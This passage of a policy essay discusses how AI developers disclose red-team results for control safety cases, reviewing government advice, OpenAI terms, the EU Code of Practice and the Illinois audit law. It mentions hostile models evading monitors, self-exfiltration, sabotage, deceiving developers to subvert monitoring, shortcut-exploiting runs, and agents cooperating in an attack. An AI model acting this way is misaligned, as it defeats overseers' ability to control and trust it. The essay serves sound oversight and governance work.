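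A reviewer with private access can use records the company would never publish, which for a red team include nearly all the useful ones. This works best for narrow questions, such as whether the company has fixed every serious hole its team found, because two competent reviewers with the same records should give the same answer. It works much less well for judging whether the team was good enough, because competent people will weigh the same facts differently and outsiders can't challenge reasoning they haven't seen.

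Readers also have to trust the reviewer. A commenter on Shlegeris's notes cited Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which the commenter said stayed quiet about fraud because Enron was too big a client to lose. Shlegeris agreed that this tension was concerning, but said Redwood depends very little on official relationships with AI developers.

Reviewers who rely only on public facts avoid this problem, since anyone can check their work. But they may have to leave the most important questions open, as Barrett's team often did. A sensible compromise is to replace private judgements with publishable facts wherever possible. Readers learn far more from "The company refused 4 of 31 requests, and we thought one refusal was unjustified" than from "the rules were reasonable", and the added detail doesn't help an attacker.

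When evidence has to stay private, Barrett and colleagues advise developers to say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. The more dangerous a wrong decision would be, the more access those reviewers should have. The software-maintenance company might write: "A confidential test supports our claim that the model cannot learn to evade the second monitor. If that test is wrong, our risk estimate is too low. Our external reviewer has seen the results." Readers would then know which step they were taking on trust and how an error in it would affect the risk estimate.

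Barrett and colleagues also want some form of open review even when part of a case stays confidential, so that more people can look for mistakes. They recognise that published criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases at all. That is a real drawback, but it would matter less to a regulator that can demand the documents.

### Advice from government institutes

The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the fullest official advice on what to withhold in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED). The institute advises evaluators to publish as much as possible by default. At a minimum, they should state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system tested, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest.

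The institute would withhold datasets with dangerous content, findings from adversarial tests that would help malicious people, and test questions that might end up in training data. How much it would share also depends on the audience. The public should get enough information to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can receive more sensitive information under suitable controls, and developers may need full details of a vulnerability to fix it.

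For adversarial tests, the institute wants evaluators to analyse what somebody could infer from the published material. This is stricter than deleting the attack instructions, since a table of results might show which type of attack worked. Evaluators should still describe the test in general terms, as long as nobody could work out the attack from the description.

The institute doubts that anyone can reliably keep public text out of training data. It recommends holding back some test questions, probably a large share, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training material. A red team's equivalent would be a set of attacks that it never publishes and reuses on later versions of the safeguards. The institute admits that evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

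UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published on behalf of an international network of government institutes, describes the Canadian paper as a case for "maximum transparency" combined with selective disclosure. It also summarises French advice that evaluators with limited resources should first establish what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. A similar test helps with borderline facts in a public report. If a detail would not change any reader's view of the red team, there is little reason to risk publishing it.

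### What OpenAI asks of outside evaluators

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessors sign nondisclosure agreements and that the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts. One requires assessors to get written approval before publishing and treats the outputs of any model OpenAI has not publicly released as confidential. Another limits confidentiality to two years, except for trade secrets.

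These terms suit tests of a model that is about to go on sale, because much of the secrecy ends at release. They would suit a control red team badly, because a hostile model that the team trained for its attacks will never go on sale. On a literal reading, that model's outputs, including the record of every failed attack, would stay confidential for much longer. One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so a reviewer who signed it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what the contract allowed OpenAI to remove. The excerpts are only illustrative, and a reviewer of a red team should negotiate different terms.

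OpenAI gives better advice on what reports should contain. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to state the claim they tested, the system, their budget and methods, and how they checked that the result was valid. Reports on safeguards should also describe which safeguards were running and how the testers drew out the strongest credible attack. All this is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". OpenAI does not say who decides whether a concern justifies leaving something out, but under the contract excerpts OpenAI would decide by giving or withholding its approval.

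The guidance contains a good example of limited disclosure. OpenAI reports that UK government testers found a single attack that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and that they built custom software to strengthen the attack. Readers learn how serious the result was and roughly what kind of effort it took, but not enough to repeat the attack.

### An invented report in three levels

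A company could organise its report on a red team around the Canadian institute's audiences. Suppose the software-maintenance company did use the six specialists. They found weaknesses in the early rounds, the company repaired most of them, and the final 200 attempts all failed. The company could divide the information like this.

| Subject | Public | Reviewer only | Never copied outside the developer |
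|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, about 3,100 hours over three months; four had beaten other safeguards that their owners thought sound | Names, CVs, timesheets and pay terms | Nothing |
| Scope | Version 3 of the safeguards, attacked by a hostile version of the deployed model with the same permissions | The brief, the rules and every request the company refused | The monitors' exact instructions and settings |
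| Findings | 14 weaknesses: 2 serious, 5 moderate and 7 minor | A general description of each, with the date and the time it took to find | Instructions or code for repeating an attack |
| Repairs | 12 of 14 fixed, including both serious ones; the other two are minor | The reasons for leaving two, and the results of retests | Technical details of the two that remain |
| Final round | 200 attempts using 11 approaches, with no successes | A log of the attempts, sorted by approach | Full transcripts and the hostile model itself |
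| Not tested | Several agents working together; attacks that take more than a week to prepare | Specific ideas the team did not try, and why | Working notes for those attacks |

The reviewer can still read the material in the last column, but only on the company's premises and machines. This would slow the review down, but attackers target reviewers too. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and had later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation that held working attacks on several companies' safeguards would be a much more attractive target.

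The public column is short, but a reader could use it to estimate how strong the evidence is. If all 200 attempts count as independent, the upper bound is about 1.5%, as before, but if only the 11 approaches do, it is about 24%. A company that published the number of attempts without the number of approaches would make its evidence look far stronger than it might be.

### Whether summary figures mislead or reveal too much

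A critic could object that figures like these give a false sense of precision. Suppose the company's safeguards and a rival's each started with 20 weaknesses. The company's red team found 14 and the company fixed 12, leaving 8. The rival's weaker red team found only 2 and the rival fixed both, leaving 18. The public would read that the company had fixed 86% of its known weaknesses and the rival 100%. The rival would look better because its red team had missed more, and both companies would learn that a strong red team hurts their reputation.

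The objection is correct about those figures on their own, but adding a figure that measures the team would answer it. If the first team had found 16 of 20 planted weaknesses and the rival's team only 4, readers could see why the second list was so short. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to publish confidence intervals, here about 56% to 94% for the first team and 6% to 44% for the second. Attackers would gain nothing, since the weaknesses existed only in a test copy.

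Severity grades can also mislead, because a developer can improve its public record by calling a serious weakness moderate, without changing any totals. The external reviewer should therefore confirm the grades and publish how many it disputed. Decisions about which results count as successes can mislead in the same way. According to OpenAI's guidance, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task it could complete, at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded runs in which the model had exploited shortcuts. When somebody has reclassified a red team's successes, the team's report should likewise give the figures from before and after the change.

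Even a summary could also reveal too much. Disclosing that two weaknesses remain unrepaired would help an attacker little, because any competent attacker already assumes that some exist and the public report does not say where they are. The list of untested attacks is riskier, since an attacker could use it to decide where to start. But leaving it out would mislead readers more than any other omission, because they would assume that the team had tried everything important.

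How much a company can safely disclose about an untested attack depends largely on whether the idea is already public. METR and Redwood have described in detail how OpenAI's agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face, so a company would tell attackers little by admitting that it has not tested agents working together. If nobody has published the idea, the company could follow Barrett's advice and say only that it has withheld one untested type of attack. The reviewer would add whether the gap was material to its verdict. The company could name the attack once it had tested the safeguards against it.

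A series of reports can also reveal more than any one of them. Suppose the company's next report lists no unrepaired weaknesses and mentions that the company has replaced one monitor. A reader who compares it with the previous report can guess that the old monitor had the weakness, and might look for another company that still uses a similar one. Someone should therefore check each new report against the earlier ones before publication.

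These precautions matter little if the company's own AI agents can read the full version in a shared folder, so the company should check what those agents can access before it debates the wording of the public summary with a reviewer.

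## What current laws and standards require

A company decides what to tell outsiders about its red team unless a law or code requires it to disclose more. The EU and Illinois have adopted rules for checking the developers of frontier models. The EU's rules set some conditions for a developer's own testers, and Illinois's audit rules concern the outside auditor. Neither defines what makes a red team adequate for a control safety case.

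### The EU's duty to test safeguards

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI a voluntary way to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers can rely on it until European standards take effect, in August 2027 or later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

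Every signatory to the code must assess the risk of losing control of its model, including through deception by the model. It must also test whether its safeguards hold "under adversarial pressure", and these tests must be broader and deeper the more its decision to go ahead depends on particular safeguards. A control safety case depends almost entirely on safeguards, so it should require especially broad and deep tests. But the code's examples of adversarial pressure are jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and hostile retraining, both of which people do to a model. A developer could test thoroughly for these without considering what the model might do to the company.

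The code counts red teaming as a method of model evaluation, so its rules for evaluation teams presumably cover red teams too. A team needs technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. The code lists three indications of these: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; and three years' work in a relevant field. If the field is new, experience in a neighbouring one counts. This avoids the problem with the EU's banking rules, under which almost nobody would have enough years of experience. But a PhD or three years in a job is only indirect evidence of skill, and the list does not include having beaten safeguards that others believed sound.

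The developer must also give the team enough computing power, staff, engineering help, information and access to the model. Under the code, giving the team at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The two engineers in the software-maintenance example had only a week. Their company could meet the benchmark for time by giving them three more weeks, but they would probably still miss a serious hole. If each week gave them the same one-in-ten chance of finding it, four weeks would raise the chance to 34%, compared with the specialists' 90%.

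The code is stricter about elicitation. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. They must also match what relevant misusers could get out of the model and give it tools equivalent to those it will have in use. A control evaluation has no misuser to match, because the attacker is the model itself. The tool requirement is more useful, because it would stop a company from testing a hostile agent without the internet access that the deployed agent will have.

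### What the EU regulator can see

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report, which is close to a safety case, has to justify the claim that the risks are acceptable, including the margin of safety, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

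The developer must also describe how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities, and what access and resources it gave its internal and external teams. The last requirement comes closest to addressing red-team adequacy. It would require the software-maintenance company to reveal whether its team had three months or one week. The code's list does not expressly include the requests the company refused or the ideas the team left untried, so the AI Office would have to ask for those.

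The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are very few for checking a red team's results. If a company had recorded 10 successes as failures among 200 attempts, there would be only a 23% chance that five random samples included at least one of them. With a single misrecorded success, the chance would be 2.5%. The AI Office may request more samples, and for a control evaluation it should request the whole log. Developers must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, so the AI Office could also review a red team's work after an incident.

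The code's rules on acceptable risk cover development and use, but the report is due only before the model goes on sale. A company may use a model internally for months before then, and many control safety cases cover this period. The safeguards could therefore fail to stop sabotage before the report is due.

The AI Act also gives the Commission powers that do not depend on a company's signature. Article 91 lets it demand information it needs to assess compliance, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to source code. These powers have applied since August 2026. An expert appointed this way could act as a second red team, but Article 92 covers access to the model, and testing a company's internal monitors would also require access to the monitors.

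Control safety cases mostly concern AI agents, and the European Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary. It has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including evaluating the safety and security of agents.

### Outside evaluators under the code

Signatories must use independent external evaluators in addition to testing internally, unless the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. They are also exempt if they search early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified. In that case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

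This exception could easily apply to control, because so few people have attacked an AI company's internal safeguards. A developer might truthfully report that nobody qualified was available, and would then decide for itself how much uncertainty to add. A regulator could reduce the temptation to rely on this exception by asking to see the call for applications, the applications received and the reasons for rejecting them.

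An evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The definition also mentions suitable policies on conflicts of interest. It is unclear how the definition would apply to Accenture, which has commercial ties to Anthropic but is so large that it may not depend on Anthropic in any ordinary sense.

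Once a model is on the market, the code gives outside evaluators stronger publication rights than METR had for its March review, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication. A developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure procedure and meet certain other conditions. The procedure may delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. These rights cover access to the model, so they would not by themselves let an evaluator publish an account of the developer's internal red team.

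The code's measure on risk culture also includes not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the competent authorities. An employee who told the AI Office that the red team had needed another month could cite this measure, but one who told METR might not be able to, because METR is not an authority. After OpenAI's dismissals, a red team member without this protection might not speak to anyone.

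### The model as an insider

The security part of the code defines an insider threat as a hostile operation by people or AI models with access to sensitive resources, so it treats a misaligned model much as a control safety case does. Signatories must protect against models that try to copy themselves to outside systems or sabotage training. Suitable measures include isolated environments and checks of training data for tampering.

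The code's methods for checking these defences do not reflect that definition. To test its measures against insiders, a company carries out "periodic personnel integrity testing", which examines people. The code separately calls for frequent red teaming of network and physical access to find security gaps. A company could do both without putting a hostile model inside its isolated environment. The general duty to test safeguards under adversarial pressure may cover this test, but it would be better if the code named it explicitly.

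The code is much more specific about outside attackers who do not work for a state. It describes them as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. This description resembles the design basis threat for nuclear plants, except that the Commission published it.

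A regulator could describe a hostile model in the same form. It might specify up to 1,000 copies that run at once, can communicate with each other, can read the company's code and messages, and have a week before anyone investigates. These figures are invented, but a company that had tested only one agent, with no access to company messages, could not claim to have met such a requirement.

### The Illinois audit

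Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to undergo an annual independent audit. The law generally follows California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, but neither of those requires an equivalent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the requirement as unique, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the most significant departure from the two earlier laws.

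The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the developer uses its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it uses third parties to judge whether its safeguards work. Each year the developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied.

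The act covers subjects relevant to AI control, but its audit provisions do not mention red teams. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including by following its own framework. Suppose the software-maintenance company were large enough to fall under the act and had promised "regular red teaming of internal safeguards" in its framework. A week's work by two engineers might well satisfy that promise. If the company had instead committed to using six specialists for 12 weeks and finding a minimum share of planted weaknesses, the auditor could check each commitment and report any shortfall.

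A cautious company therefore has a reason to promise little. The act does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, so a company that called the engineers' exercise rigorous could violate the act. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Because there is no agreed standard for a red team, many descriptions of a weak one could pass as reasonable.

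The act requires the auditing firm to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Those people need not have attacked safeguards themselves. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. If the framework relies on red teaming, there is a strong argument that the log of attempts is necessary material. The act gives the auditor no express right to interview the red team or repeat its attacks.

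The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act's definitions do not cover "financial interest". A shareholding would surely count, but a joint sales business like Accenture's with Anthropic is less clear, and somebody will probably have to settle the question before 2028.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it safely can. This roughly matches METR's criteria of scope and justification, but nobody has to state whether the missing text mattered to the verdict. The audit report must assess the company's "internal controls", which a reader could easily mistake for AI control. In auditing, the term means a company's management arrangements, such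 as giving named senior staff the authority to enforce the rules.

The act also gives developers 72 hours to report a model that deceives them to subvert their monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The rule excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. This is sensible, because a company that had to report every successful attack by its own red team would have a reason to hire a weaker one. An auditor who learned of a real incident could check whether the red team had ever tried the same method.

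### Levels of assurance and kinds of assessment

The law leaves much open, so reviewers will look to voluntary proposals to decide how far to trust an assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how confident readers can be in an audit's findings. Charnock and colleagues' similarly named levels instead grade the access an evaluator gets, so an auditor could have excellent access and still offer limited assurance.

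At the first level, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

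A first-level audit of a red team might accept the company's account of who was on the team and how long they worked. In a second-level audit, the auditor would expect to see timesheets, the log and the list of refused requests. No audit can yet assure a regulator that the company has not hidden a successful attack, because the methods for checking this do not exist.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's. This would help with red teams, because a company that sets the standard for its own team will probably set one the team can meet. Their proposed accreditation scheme for auditors includes endorsements for specialities. An endorsement could be added for attacking internal safeguards, although they do not suggest it.

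The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts outside assessments by purpose in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). For confirmation, assessors check whether the developer's tests were sound and support its conclusions. For robustness, they test the same safety claims with different methods, including attacks on safeguards. For supplementation, they add outside skill or staff to the developer's own work.

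These labels are useful because companies can describe very different things as third-party involvement. An outsider who reads the red team's log and repeats some of its attacks provides confirmation. A second red team with its own methods provides robustness. Two consultants who join the developer's red team for a month provide supplementation. They may improve the team, but nobody outside it has checked its work. A safety case that claims outside involvement should state which of the three took place.

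In its report, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewing documents has limits, because they describe how a company intended its system to work and may not match what it actually runs. The Forum also lists errors that reviewers commonly find in safety arguments, including overconfidence about the attacker's limits and treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. A company makes the second error when it relies on a weak red team having found no problems. However, the report describes current and emerging practice among the Forum's members, and it acknowledges that prescribed standards did not yet exist.

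### Guidance that leaves red teams out

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026 as a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. It covers tests that a computer can score, and expressly excludes red teaming, tests of safeguards, tests of agents and tests of how a model tends to behave. A control evaluation usually involves at least the first three. The document also excludes interpreting the results, which is the hardest part of judging a failed attack.

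Parts of it could still help a reviewer. Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start. If they adjust their method between runs, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the result. A red team with this record could show whether its hostile model was still improving when the test ended. Evaluators should also compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The network may cover red teaming in a later document.

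NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a general framework for choosing tests. NIST planned to pass the finished draft to the private committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. The outline contains no detailed requirements because NIST thought the field was developing too quickly to standardise them. It also notes that people in AI use the term "red teaming" inconsistently, and in ways that conflict with its use in other fields. This inconsistency matters for an audit like the one in Illinois, because a company that promises red teaming might mean a few days of trying offensive prompts.

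The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked NIST to add an appendix with separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI. Even that appendix might not cover AI control, because testing a model's capabilities and testing the safeguards around it require different skills.

### What each text covers

The table compares the four texts that set or propose conditions for people who test or review frontier AI. The first column shows whose work each text covers.

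| Text, and whose work it governs | Skill | Resources | Access | Independence | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's code: the developer's evaluators and outside ones | PhD, published method, three years' experience or an equivalent | At least 20 business days for most tests; adequate staff and computing power | Adequate for the test, including versions with fewer safeguards | Outside evaluators must not depend on the developer | Methods, results, samples and resources go to the AI Office |
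| Illinois General Assembly's act: the outside auditor | Demonstrated competence, with experience of hiring frontier-safety experts | No minimum | All materials reasonably necessary | No financial interest either way; fee cannot depend on the result | Developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal: the outside auditor | Deep expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance | Subcontractors or consortia to fill gaps in expertise | Model internals, company records and staff interviews, according to the level of assurance | Disclosure of financial ties; cooling-off periods between jobs | Scope, level of assurance, reasoning and recommendations |
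| Frontier Model Forum's report: the outside assessor | Expertise suited to the risk | Enough time for thorough analysis | Documents, and a nearly identical model for repeat tests | Independent judgement | Recommendations the developer can act on |

Only the EU code sets conditions for the developer's own team. Under the other three, even an excellent reviewer would have no agreed standard for judging the red team. None of the four requires measuring how many known weaknesses a team can find.

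### Whether to fix a standard now

The lack of a standard favours developers, because each can call its own red team adequate. The EU code does not fully prevent this. It defines "best practice" as what developers themselves accept as best. It also often requires the state of the art, but nobody has established what that is for a control red team. In Illinois, auditors will check companies against frameworks that the companies wrote.

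The EU code's figure of 20 business days is crude, but outsiders can compare it with what developers do. Without it, a developer could call a one-week evaluation normal and nobody could show otherwise.

The case against acting now is that a rule may require methods that soon stop working. A standard written in June 2026 might have required tests of one hostile agent at a time, and a month later hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack. Revision may also be slow. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter suggested reviewing it regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. In two years, the tasks that leading models can complete would become about fifty times longer if growth continued at the pace the UK AI Security Institute has estimated.

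A minimum can also become a target. If a rule calls for four weeks of red teaming, managers who might have allowed ten may allow only four, and after an incident the company could cite its compliance in its defense. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, although they regard high standards as urgent.

The objections to fixed methods and scores are strong, but they apply much less to rules about records. A regulator could already require a developer to keep the full log of attempts, write down its criteria for success before the test, list every request it refused and record who decided to stop testing. These requirements don't depend on which attacks are current, so a new kind of attack would not make them obsolete.

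Minimum scores, such as a share of planted weaknesses found, should not be required until someone has tried them on real control red teams. Even then, it would be better to put them in guidance than in legislation. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that would need government approval for its standards but could revise them at the speed of the private sector. Such a body could change a threshold in months.

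Good records are of little use to a regulator whose staff can't interpret them. An official who has never attacked safeguards can check that a test lasted 20 days, but can't tell whether 200 attempts were based on eleven different ideas or only two. The EU safety chapter's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that its staff had no time to follow developments in frontier AI. A regulator in that position may prefer a simple minimum requirement, even a poor one, because its staff can enforce it.

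Illinois's emergency management agency must report on the act by 1 January 2029 and every year after that, and may recommend changes. By 2029, the first audits should show what developers have promised about their red teams and whether those promises were specific enough for an auditor to check.
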